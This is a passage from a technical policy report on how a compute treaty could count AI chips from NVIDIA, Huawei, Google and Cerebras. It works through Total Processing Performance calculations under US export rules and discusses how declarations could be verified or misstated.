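# Counting AI compute across NVIDIA, Huawei, Google and wafer-scale chips under a treaty

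## What a compute treaty counts, and how AI chips do their work

A compute treaty is an agreement between states to limit or monitor the computing hardware that trains and runs AI systems. No such treaty is in force. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), but neither step limits chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement in which the two countries lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training and keeps large groups of AI chips under inspection.

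A compute treaty needs a unit that lets states add up very different chips. Suppose one state declares 60,000 NVIDIA GPUs, 20,000 Google TPUs and 200 wafer-sized Cerebras chips, all from American companies, and the other declares 150,000 Ascend processors from the Chinese company Huawei. Counting chips won't show whether either state has exceeded the limit, because one Cerebras chip is a square of silicon about 21.5 centimetres on a side, while a recent Ascend is two much smaller pieces in one housing. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the warships of five powers by displacement. A ton of displacement is the same in every navy, but operations per second are harder to compare because chipmakers differ in which operations they count.

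### Capacity, work and capability

The parties have to decide what to count before they pick a unit. They could count capacity, which is the number of operations per second that the installed hardware performs at full speed. They could count work, which is the total number of operations that the hardware carries out over a training run or a year. Or they could count capability, which is what the hardware can train or run, including how large a model fits in its memory and whether thousands of chips can share one training job.

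FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. FLOP stands for floating-point operations and measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second and measures capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and notes that a threshold can use either unit or Total Processing Performance (TPP), the US export-control rating built from a chip's speed and bit length.

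Time and utilization turn capacity into work. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves, so:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Scher and colleagues give an example with 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. In 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them at 50 percent utilization perform about 1.58 × 10^16 per second. At that rate, the group reaches 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Halving the utilization would lengthen the 7.3 days to 14.6, and switching the chips off would stop the work, but neither would change the group's capacity.

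Capacity therefore sets only an upper bound on work. But inspectors can establish capacity by visiting a building and counting the chips, whereas finished work leaves little behind to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to account for the work done with a known capacity. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, verifiers check the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. This works only if the parties agree how much each make of chip can do in an hour.

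Capability is the hardest of these to measure. Scher and Thiergart discuss a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry generated text to users, but not the much larger streams of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Such a group has the same capacity as 128 chips with fast links in every direction, but is far less useful for a large training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* includes memory and the connections between devices, as well as operations per second, among the measurable features of compute. Memory and connections mainly affect capability.

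Governments worry most about what a finished AI model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit that directly, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

### How an AI chip computes

A neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weights. To process a sentence or an image, the computer repeatedly multiplies tables of input numbers by tables of weights, which is called matrix multiplication. To get each number in the result, the chip takes one row of the first table and one column of the second, multiplies their numbers pair by pair, and keeps a running sum. With the row (2, 3) and the column (4, 5), it computes 2 × 4 = 8, then adds 3 × 5 = 15 to get 23. Each step, a multiplication followed by an addition to the sum, is called a multiply-accumulate (MAC) and by convention counts as two operations.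 Multiplying two 128-by-128 tables produces 16,384 numbers that take 128 MACs each, for a total of 2,097,152 MACs, or about 4.2 million operations.

AI chips do this in a dedicated block of circuitry called the matrix unit. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes one common design, the systolic array, in which thousands of multiply-accumulators sit in a grid and pass numbers directly to their neighbours. The third-generation TPU has two 128-by-128 grids on each processor. If every multiplier in one grid completes a MAC on each tick of the chip's clock, the grid finishes the example above in 128 ticks, plus some time to fill and empty.

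A vector unit handles most of the rest, such as adding two lists number by number, and is more flexible but much slower than the matrix unit. According to *Ascend to Science* (2026), the matrix cores in Huawei's chips reach their very high speed only when the work comes in regular blocks with plenty of arithmetic for each number fetched. An AI chip's advertised speed is normally that of its matrix unit.

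Bit length is the number of bits used to store each number that goes into an operation, commonly 16, 8 or 4. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take up less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them in the same time. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a treaty inspector can learn very little from a chip's speed without knowing the bit length.

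Manufacturers make chips on discs of silicon called wafers, which they normally cut into many pieces called dies. The package is the housing around one or more dies, and it is usually what a buyer means by "a chip". Most AI packages also hold high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor so that weights can reach it quickly. The interconnect carries data from one chip to another, which matters because the largest models do not fit on a single chip, and training them takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

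A chip's peak speed assumes that every multiplier works on every clock cycle. Real workloads fall short, often because data doesn't reach the multipliers fast enough. JAX's *How to Think About TPUs*, a guide for programmers, explains that a TPU loads weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into memory on the chip, then into a systolic array that performs around 200 trillion multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per second. If the loading is slower than the arithmetic, the array is idle part of the time.

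*StrataCL* (2026) gives a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second for one die of Huawei's Ascend 910C, enough to deliver 800 billion 16-bit numbers each second. At that speed, an array that can do 200 trillion MACs per second stays busy only if the chip uses each number roughly 250 times after fetching it. Training reuses numbers heavily because it runs large batches of text through the same weights. Writing a reply to a single user, one word at a time, hardly reuses them, so most of the array's peak capacity goes unused.

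### Four kinds of chip

NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) began as hardware for drawing images and now contain matrix units and a large number of more general cores. The H100 has become a common yardstick. Scher and colleagues define their "H100-equivalent" by its 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and list its memory as 80 gigabytes. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) stresses how closely NVIDIA couples each GPU to its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). When a model outgrows that memory, engineers have to split it across several GPUs and synchronize them.

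Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is a more specialised design, built around a few large systolic arrays, with a vector unit and HBM to supply both with data. Google also designs TPUs to work in very large groups. Its slides for Hot Chips (2025), a chip-design conference, show Ironwood-generation chips grouped into "superpods", where a dedicated interconnect links them in a three-dimensional grid. Traffic between superpods travels through separate network cards.

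Huawei calls its Ascend chips neural processing units (NPUs). Its CloudMatrix384 system joins 384 of them, each a package of two identical dies. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), each die has 24 matrix cores, which Huawei calls cube cores, and 48 vector cores, and the two dies share eight stacks of memory. The chip does 8-bit arithmetic on whole numbers and has no dedicated circuits for the 8-bit floating-point format used in the H100 calculation above.

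An Ascend chip's name does not determine its specifications. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) tested the newer Ascend 950PR and found many variants of the 950 line, with different core counts and amounts of memory. Some may exist only for testing. The rest exist because only a fraction of dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so Huawei sorts them into grades. The unit they tested had 28 cube cores. Because of this variation, a declaration of "10,000 Ascend 950PR" would not establish the chips' actual capacity.

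Cerebras makes each processor from a whole wafer instead of cutting the wafer into chips. Its third Wafer-Scale Engine, the WSE-3, has 900,000 small cores. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) describes how each core has 48 kilobytes of its own memory and exchanges data only with its four immediate neighbours. The cores' memory totals 44 gigabytes. The wafer has no HBM, and the weights of larger models are stored in a separate memory system outside it. The design is now commercially important enough that a treaty would need to cover it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a deal worth more than $10 billion for 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

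### Checking chips from outside

Some chips can already produce evidence about their own use. The H100 has a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields code and data even from the hardware's owner and can produce evidence of what software is running inside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates NVIDIA's version as the most relevant to AI governance at present, because it is on the AI chip itself rather than mainly on the ordinary processor next to it. If a treaty relied on such features, inspectors could learn more about the use of NVIDIA's chips than about the others. China would also have to trust reports from NVIDIA's chips, and the United States would have to trust reports from Huawei's.

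Neither is likely to agree, and inspecting the chips would not easily reassure them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could hide a flaw in a block of circuitry bought from a third party, alter individual transistors, or swap a die inside the package, and no software update can repair any of these afterwards.

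This is why there is interest in an external module, a separate tamper-evident device that attaches to servers of any make and reports to treaty verifiers. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe its two main parts: a processor with an auditable design that checks how the AI chip is being used, and an enclosure that shows whether anyone has interfered. Their design goals include compatibility with different types of AI chip. They also estimate that new chips with built-in monitoring hardware would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Adding a module to existing servers avoids most of that wait and also works in countries that cannot buy NVIDIA's newest products.

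Petrie and Aarne concede that an attacker may find the module, as an add-on, easier to separate from the chip than a built-in part. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect features inside the chip to give the clearest view of its activity, if they can be made secure against an untrusted supplier. The states also still have to trust the module. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid this problem with a device on the data centre's outside connections. Passive splitters in its optical fibres let each side watch what the other side's electronics do, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor.

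### What vendor-neutral means

A count is vendor-neutral if chips with the same useful capacity get the same number, whoever made them. One can test this by timing two chips on the same agreed set of AI workloads. If they take equally long, their ratings should match, and if one takes half as long as the other, its rating should be twice as high.

Advertised speeds fail this test because they don't all count the same operations. Cerebras publishes a peak of 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the WSE-3, but this figure assumes sparsity, meaning that it includes multiplications by zero which the chip skips. The H100's figure of 989 trillion does not include skipped operations. Dividing the first figure by the second would count each wafer as 126 H100s, so the 200 wafers in the opening example would add about 25,000 H100s to their owner's total. Some of that capacity may not exist,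 and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that Cerebras has disclosed no speed that excludes the skipped operations.

No single rating can pass the test on every workload, because a wafer with its memory next to its cores may be far ahead of a group of GPUs on one job and behind on another. The parties would have to agree on the workloads and accept some error. Scher and colleagues think operations per second matter more than memory or any other property of the chip. That is a reasonable assumption for training, but it looks weaker for serving users, where slow memory may keep a chip from ever getting near its peak speed.

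Software also complicates the meaning of "useful". In September 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released versions of several of its programming tools for Ascend chips, and Shan and Patel say this kind of engineering is what makes Huawei's hardware useful for DeepSeek's models. Under a treaty that counted the speed chips achieve today, each such release could raise the count for every Ascend fleet even if no new chips were added. It seems better to take "useful capacity" to mean the speed a chip can reach with mature software, because code spreads much faster than hardware, and a state that fears a sudden breach has to worry about what the other side's chips could do after a few months of programming.

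## Calculating Total Processing Performance for four kinds of chip

Total Processing Performance (TPP) rates a chip by its theoretical peak speed, so better software for Ascend chips would not change their rating. It multiplies that speed by bit length, which lets an inspector compare a chip advertised at 8 bits with one advertised at 16. US officials designed TPP to sort chips into those that need an export licence and those that don't. For that purpose, a 10 percent error matters only if the chip is close to a threshold. Under a treaty, the same error would carry over into the total for a state with 150,000 of the chips.

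### The legal definition

US export officials published the formula in the Federal Register in October 2023, in the technical notes to entry 3A090 of their list of controlled goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) repeats the notes almost word for word. The Bureau is the agency in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its formula is:

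TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate in trillions of multiply-accumulates (MACs) per second, and the factor of 2 counts each MAC as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest number being multiplied, regardless of the precision of the running sum. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input, the bit length is 16.

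Under the instructions, an exporter calculates the TPP of each processing unit separately and adds the results. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter compares the highest TPP with the thresholds. If the chip can run faster by skipping multiplications by zero, the exporter uses only its dense rate, which is its speed when it carries out every multiplication.

The speed must be the highest theoretically possible, which the Bureau assumes is the highest value the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure". "Annual" is presumably a typo for "a manual", though it was in the 2023 text and was still there in 2025. A treaty would need to be clearer about which documents count, because this clause determines the source of most ratings.

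### The current thresholds

Chips that reach the main TPP threshold of 4,800 fall under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip reaches the threshold at 600 trillion 8-bit or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, since 600 × 8 and 300 × 16 both equal 4,800. NVIDIA's A100, a leading AI chip in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP of 4,992 is just above the threshold.

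Lower TPP thresholds apply to chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the applicable die area. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its density is 5.92 or more. Below that density, the milder part, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both parts unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

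Two rules from 2026 add much higher TPP limits. One, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers exports from the United States to China and Macau. Officials normally presume that they will refuse a licence for a controlled chip, but under this January rule they consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the exporter meets other conditions. The rule gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Officials appear to have set the TPP limit to fit existing products, since AMD's earlier MI300X, which performs 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, has a TPP of 20,918.

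The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, in any country, that supplies large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, the sum over all the chips involved. That is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

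### Rating the H100 step by step

The datasheet from NVIDIA lists 1,979 TFLOPS for the H100's 16-bit matrix arithmetic, where one TFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations per second. An asterisk marks this as a speed with sparsity, which on NVIDIA's chips is double the dense rate. The figure applies to the SXM version, a module for servers built around it. The calculation goes:

1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 TFLOPS, the dense rate

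989.5 ÷ 2 = 494.75 MacTOPS

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

The last two steps halve the number and then double it again, because NVIDIA already counted each MAC as two operations. Multiplying the dense TFLOPS directly by the bit length is quicker. The formula's factor of 2 is needed only when the starting figure is in MACs.

Two mistakes give the same wrong result, 31,664. An official might mistake 989.5 for a number of MACs and double it once too often, or might forget to remove sparsity and calculate 1,979 × 16. Inspectors could not tell from a declared figure of 31,664 which mistake a state's officials had made. Making both mistakes gives 63,328.

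The exporter then has to repeat the calculation for the other formats. At 8 bits, the H100's dense rate is 1,979 TFLOPS, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. At 64 bits, its matrix units reach 67 TFLOPS, which gives only 4,288. The H100's Total Processing Performance is the highest of these values, 15,832.

The January 2026 rule supports this reading because it gives the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. NVIDIA lists the H200's peak speed as 1,979 TFLOPS, the same as the H100's, with a footnote because the figure includes sparsity. That figure would give the H200 a TPP of 31,664, while the dense rate gives one below 21,000.

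### The ratings

The table applies the formula to chips from all four makers. "Published" means the maker has stated the rate, "inferred" means the rate follows from other figures, and "missing" means a treaty office would still have to obtain it. All rates are for 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Dense rate | TPP | Basis of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 989.5 | 15,832 | Published by NVIDIA with sparsity, then halved |
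| NVIDIA H100 PCIe | 756.5 | 12,104 | Published by NVIDIA with sparsity, then halved |
| NVIDIA H200 SXM | 989.5 | 15,832 | Published by NVIDIA with sparsity, then halved |
| NVIDIA H200 NVL | 835.5 | 13,368 | Published by NVIDIA with sparsity, then halved |
| NVIDIA H20 | missing | – | Missing |
| NVIDIA Blackwell GPU | 2,500 | 40,000 | Inferred from a rounded figure for two GPUs |
| Huawei Ascend 910 (2019), fastest model | 320 | 5,120 | Published by Huawei, matrix units only |
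| Huawei Ascend 910B, fastest model | 400 | 6,400 | Published by Huawei, matrix and vector units |
| Huawei Ascend 910B3 | 313 | 5,008 | Published by Huawei, matrix and vector units |
| Huawei Ascend 910B4 | 280 | 4,480 | Published by Huawei, matrix and vector units |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, two dies | 752 | 12,032 | Inferred from cores and an assumed clock |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | missing | – | Missing; one tested unit had 28 matrix cores |
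| Google TPU in JAX's guide | 200 or 400 | 3,200 or 6,400 | Inferred; the unit of the source figure is doubtful |
| Google Ironwood TPU | missing | – | Missing |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | missing | – | Published only with sparsity, as 125,000 |

The figures in the NVIDIA rows are the most certain. For the H200, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists dense rates of 989 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits, which agree with the halved figures. A declaration would still need to specify the version of the H100, because the PCIe version, a card that plugs into ordinary servers, has a TPP 24 percent below that of the SXM module.

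The Blackwell row rests on weaker evidence, an anonymous page on micronode.ru called *NVIDIA GPU Cheatsheet*. The page covers the GB200, which combines two Blackwell GPUs with an ordinary processor, and lists dense rates of 5,000 TFLOPS at 16 bits, 10,000 at 8 and 20,000 at 4. Halving each rate and multiplying by its bit length gives one GPU a TPP of 40,000 in all three formats. The figures are rounded, so the true rating could differ by a few percent, but it would still be about two and a half times the H100's and far above the limit of 21,000.

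### How CSET reconstructed the Ascend 910B

Huawei's ratings show what can happen when a maker changes how it counts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reviewed the technical documents for two generations of Ascend chips and for more than 20 server products that contain them. The first generation is the Ascend 910 of 2019, which the Taiwanese company TSMC made until US controls ended that arrangement in 2020. The second is the Ascend 910B, which first appears in documents from October 2022 and which CSET believes the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes. Anyone compiling a register could confuse the two, because one first-generation model is called the "Ascend 910 B", with a space.

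The first generation has 30 to 32 active cores, each with one matrix unit and one vector unit. The second has only 20 to 25, each with one matrix unit and two vector units. CSET calculated the speed of the second-generation models as:

TFLOPS = 8,704 operations per cycle per core × number of cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

This calculation exposed an error in Huawei's documents, which gave the 910B3 and the 910B4 the same number of cores and the same clock speed, 1.65 GHz, but different peak speeds, 313 and 280 TFLOPS. CSET tried 1.8 GHz for the 910B3, the clock speed of another model in the series, and got 313. With 20 cores, the number these figures imply, the arithmetic is 8,704 × 20 × 1.8 ÷ 1,000 = 313.3. CSET concluded that the 1.65 GHz listed for the 910B3 was a mistake. The correction matters for the US threshold because it raises the chip's TPP from about 4,596 to 5,013.

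The fastest Ascend 910 reaches 320 TFLOPS in Huawei's documents, and the fastest 910B reaches 400. CSET attributed 40 TFLOPS of the 80 TFLOPS difference to a faster clock and 20 to a second vector unit in each core. The remaining 20 came from a change in accounting, because Huawei included the vector units in the 910B's peak speed but not in the 910's.

The old chip would have reached 340 TFLOPS under the new counting method, so better hardware accounts for 60 of the 80 TFLOPS increase. The new method alone raises the old chip's TPP from 5,120 to 5,440.

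CSET also suggests why Huawei once left the vector units out. A technical paper on the first generation describes the matrix and vector units as working in parallel, so their speeds can be added. But programmers apparently could not use the vector units for machine-learning calculations until the second generation. If this is right, Huawei had a reason for each method, but the two published figures still don't measure the same thing.

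The vector units' share of the 910B's rating is less certain. Subtracting both of CSET's vector-related amounts from 400 leaves 360 TFLOPS for the matrix units, or a TPP of 5,760. CSET's formula implies a smaller share for the vector units. If a cube core, Huawei's matrix unit, has 16 × 16 × 16 multipliers, it performs 4,096 MACs per cycle, or 8,192 operations. That would leave 512 of the formula's 8,704 operations for the vector units, about 6 percent, and put the matrix-only TPP near 6,020. Only a more detailed disclosure from Huawei would resolve the discrepancy.

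The two-die 910C has 48 matrix cores and, like the 910B, two vector units per matrix core. If the cores are otherwise unchanged and run at 1.8 GHz, the same formula gives 8,704 × 48 × 1.8 ÷ 1,000 = 752 TFLOPS and a TPP of 12,032. This is an estimate because the clock speed is assumed.

CSET found that early documents listed 50 cores for the 910C and later ones listed 24, and concluded that Huawei had cut the specifications back to those of the 910B. A chip with 24 cores would have a TPP of about 6,016. But the 910C that Huawei describes in its CloudMatrix384 system clearly has two dies, so 12,032 is the better estimate for that product. The later documents may have listed the cores of only one die. Until Huawei explains the discrepancy, an entry for "Ascend 910C" could be wrong by a factor of two.

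### Whether the rule counts vector units

The wording of the rule favours Huawei's newer method. The formula covers "all processing units on the integrated circuit" and makes no exception for vector units. To count, a unit must be able to multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. A vector unit that can do this has its own MacTOPS figure, and the exporter should add its TPP to the matrix unit's. Because the rule requires the theoretical maximum, it also doesn't matter whether programmers could access the unit in 2019.

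But for the first Ascend 910, assuming the maker's highest claim gives a lower TPP than adding up the units. Huawei's published 320 TFLOPS gives 5,120, while the sum of the units gives 5,440. The notes don't specify which figure applies when the claim is lower than the sum. The most natural reading is that the sum defines TPP and the published claim is a convenient substitute. However, an exporter with only a brochure would report 5,120, and an official with the same brochure would have no reason to object.

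Whether the vector units are counted determines whether the 910B3 reaches the main threshold of 4,800. Its published speed gives a TPP of 5,008. Without the vector units, the TPP falls to about 4,710 if they account for 6 percent of the speed, or about 4,510 if they account for 10 percent. The chip might still fall under 3A090.a because of its performance density, but not because of its TPP alone.

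The usual TPP rating for NVIDIA's H100, 15,832, leaves out comparable hardware. Besides its matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, the H100 has general cores that NVIDIA rates at 67 TFLOPS at 32 bits. These are also processing units that can multiply and accumulate. Their TPP is 67 × 32 = 2,144, and including it raises the H100's total by 13.5 percent, to 17,976.

Under the definition, the exporter calculates each unit's peak and adds them up, even though the H100 may not be able to run both kinds of core at full speed together in real workloads, since they share memory and power. It is less clear whether the exporter may combine a 16-bit rating for the matrix units with a 32-bit rating for the general cores. The instruction to add the TPP of each unit suggests so, but the instruction to pick the highest value among the chip's bit lengths could mean that the whole chip must use a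 single format. NVIDIA's table gives 16-bit speeds only for the Tensor Cores.

By the published figures, one H100 equals 2.47 of Huawei's fastest 910Bs. Counting the H100's general cores as well raises this to 2.81. A treaty that used both makers' published figures unadjusted would therefore overstate Huawei's fleet relative to NVIDIA's by more than 13 percent, even though neither company had made a false statement.

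The parties could avoid this by counting only the matrix units or by counting all units. Counting only matrix units is simpler and closer to the work that matters for AI, but it would leave out a chip that did all its multiplication in vector units, and it would lead to arguments about what a matrix unit is. Counting all units follows the existing text and is harder to exploit, but it requires each maker to disclose the speed of units it may never have advertised.

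### Rating a TPU from its grids

Google's TPU concentrates its arithmetic in a few systolic arrays, so it should be the easiest of the four to rate from its design. At 1 GHz, or a billion clock ticks per second, the 16,384 multiply-accumulators of a 128-by-128 grid reach at most 16.4 MacTOPS. With 16-bit inputs:

2 × 16.384 × 16 = 524 TPP per grid per GHz

An inspector can calculate the matrix part of the rating by multiplying the number of grids by the clock speed in GHz and then by 524. At 1 GHz, a chip would need ten such grids to pass 4,800.

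The calculation also helps check published speeds. JAX's guide for TPU programmers mentions a systolic array that performs around 200 trillion MACs per second. Taken literally, this means 400 trillion operations per second and a TPP of 6,400 at 16 bits. A single 128-by-128 grid would need a clock of about 12 GHz, more than six times the 1.8 GHz of Huawei's 910B3. The figure must therefore cover several grids or a larger one, or the guide may have used "MACs" for individual operations, which would make the TPP 3,200.

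The main US threshold lies between the two values, so this double-counting error changes which side of the threshold the chip falls on. The guide teaches people to write fast programs, and a factor of two in a passing remark does its readers little harm, but a treaty office should not take a rating from it. For Ironwood, the generation in Google's superpods, the office would need the peak dense rate in each format, and the number and size of the grids to check that rate.

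### The WSE-3's advertised speed

If the 125 petaFLOPS (125,000 TFLOPS) that Cerebras advertises for the WSE-3 were a dense 16-bit rate, the wafer would have a TPP of 125,000 × 16 = 2,000,000.

But the advertised speed includes skipped multiplications, and Cerebras has disclosed no dense rate. So 2,000,000 is only an upper limit on the wafer's TPP under the US rule, assuming the published figure is accurate.

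The true value depends on how much of the 125 petaFLOPS comes from skipping zeros. If sparsity doubles the wafer's speed, as it does on NVIDIA's chips, the dense TPP is 1,000,000, equivalent to 63 H100s. If sparsity multiplies the speed by eight, the dense TPP is 250,000, equivalent to 16 H100s. There is no good reason to assume that NVIDIA's factor of two applies to the Cerebras wafer, because its design is different.

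The WSE-3 has 900,000 cores, so each would have to perform about 139 billion operations per second to reach the advertised speed. At a clock speed of 1 GHz, that is nearly 70 MACs per tick from a very small core. If each core instead had eight 16-bit multipliers, the whole wafer would do 14,400 TFLOPS at that clock speed and have a TPP of 230,400. The eight multipliers and the clock speed are only illustrative, but Cerebras could settle the question by disclosing how many MACs each core performs per tick and the maximum clock speed.

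Officials can classify the wafer correctly under US export controls without knowing its dense rate, because its Total Processing Performance would stay above 4,800 unless skipping zeros multiplied its speed by more than 416. A treaty that counts compute would need the dense rate. At the advertised speed, the 200 wafers count as about 25,000 H100s, but if skipping zeros multiplies their speed by eight, they count as only about 3,200. Their owner would have a strong reason to declare the smaller number, and the other side would have no published figure to dispute it with.

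### What depends on the maker's disclosures

The same formula applies to all four makers' chips because an NVIDIA Tensor Core, a Huawei cube core, a TPU grid and a Cerebras core all multiply numbers and add up the results. Two chips that perform the same number of MACs per second at the same bit length get the same TPP, whoever designed them. Huawei's 910C does its 8-bit arithmetic on whole numbers and the H100 can do it in floating point, but this doesn't affect their TPP because the formula depends on the numbers' bit length, not their format.

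Companies report the chip speeds used in this calculation in different ways. NVIDIA publishes speeds with sparsity, but the dense rate is easy to recover. Huawei publishes dense speeds that include vector units for one generation but not for another. Nobody outside Cerebras can work out the dense rate from the speed it publishes. Some of these differences raise a chip's rating and others lower it, so a treaty could not correct for them with a single adjustment.

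The US rule relies on the maker's highest claimed speed, which works rather well for export control. A company that sells chips wants to advertise a high speed, and that makes it harder to report a low one to regulators. A maker has no such incentive for a chip it never sells, so a state could design a processor for its own data centres, advertise nothing, and declare whatever speed it liked. Even a commercial maker might start to advertise lower speeds once each advertised TFLOPS used up part of its country's allowance.

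In the January 2025 rule that added checks on chip manufacturing, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that companies trying to evade the controls may misstate their chips' performance to the factories that make them. A factory's contract may not let it analyse the design file, and performance can be hard to assess even with the file. A customer can also order a modest die and later have another company package it into a product that exceeds the thresholds.

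The Bureau responded by relying less on declared performance. A factory exporting an advanced chip must presume that it falls under 3A090.a if the Bureau has not approved or authorized the chip's designer. One way to overcome the presumption is for the factory or an approved packaging company to attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed the options for overcoming the presumption for some designers.

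A treaty could keep the TPP formula but take its inputs from a declaration of the chip's design instead of the maker's brochure. For each type of processing unit, the maker would declare how many units are active, how many MACs each performs per clock cycle in every number format with no operations skipped, and the highest clock speed the chip can sustain. Anyone could then recalculate the rating, as CSET did for the 910B, and check that the figures are consistent. This kind of check revealed the 910B3's wrong clock speed without anyone opening a chip. A false declaration with consistent numbers would still pass, so inspectors would also have to run the chips and time them.

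## Choosing which operations count: number formats and sparsity

Before inspectors can time a chip, the parties must agree on which operations to time. One chip may multiply 64-bit numbers for physics simulations, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers for training and 4-bit numbers for answering users, each at a different speed. Some chips also skip multiplications by zero. Under the TPP formula, an operation counts in proportion to its bit length, and a skipped operation does not count. The choice of number format can change a state's total by a factor of two or more, and so can the choice of whether to count skipped operations.

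### What each format can store

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, which sets the number's size, and the rest hold the mantissa, or digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps. The name E4M3 means four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, plus the sign bit. An integer format such as INT8 has no exponent, and its 256 values are evenly spaced.

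Range in the table is the number of doublings from the smallest positive value to the largest. Precision is the number of values a format can represent between one power of two and the next. In most formats, precision is lower for the very smallest numbers.

| Format | Bits | Largest value | Range in doublings | Values per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 2,098 | 4.5 × 10^15 |
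| FP32 | 32 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 277 | 8.4 million |
| BF16 | 16 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 261 | 128 |
| FP16 | 16 | 65,504 | 40 | 1,024 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 57,344 | 32 | 4 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 448 | 18 | 8 |
| HiF8 (Huawei) | 8 | 32,768 | 38 | 8 near 1, fewer further out |
| INT8 | 8 | 127 | 7 | 1 to 64 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

AI developers have moved steadily down this table to formats with fewer bits. *Ascend HiFloat8 Format for Deep Learning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) dates the first 32-bit training on GPUs to 2006, the shift to 16 bits to 2017, and the first commercial 8-bit training to 2022, when NVIDIA shipped the H100. Google's BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 bits cut off, so it keeps almost all of the range but loses most of the precision.

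At 8 bits, neither FP8 layout has enough of both range and precision. Developers tend to use E4M3 for weights and E5M2 for gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, because gradients vary more in size. HiF8, which Luo and colleagues designed at Huawei, is meant to replace both layouts. It has an extra field that gives the length of the exponent, so numbers close to 1 have a short exponent and three mantissa bits, while very large and very small numbers have a longer exponent and fewer mantissa bits.

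TPP treats all four 8-bit formats alike because they have the same bit length. Huawei rates its Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion operations per second in both HiF8 and FP8. A treaty that gave more weight to operations in better formats would have to revisit its grading whenever a chipmaker introduced a new one. It would also give chipmakers a reason to present their formats as worse than they are.

### Block scales and wide accumulators

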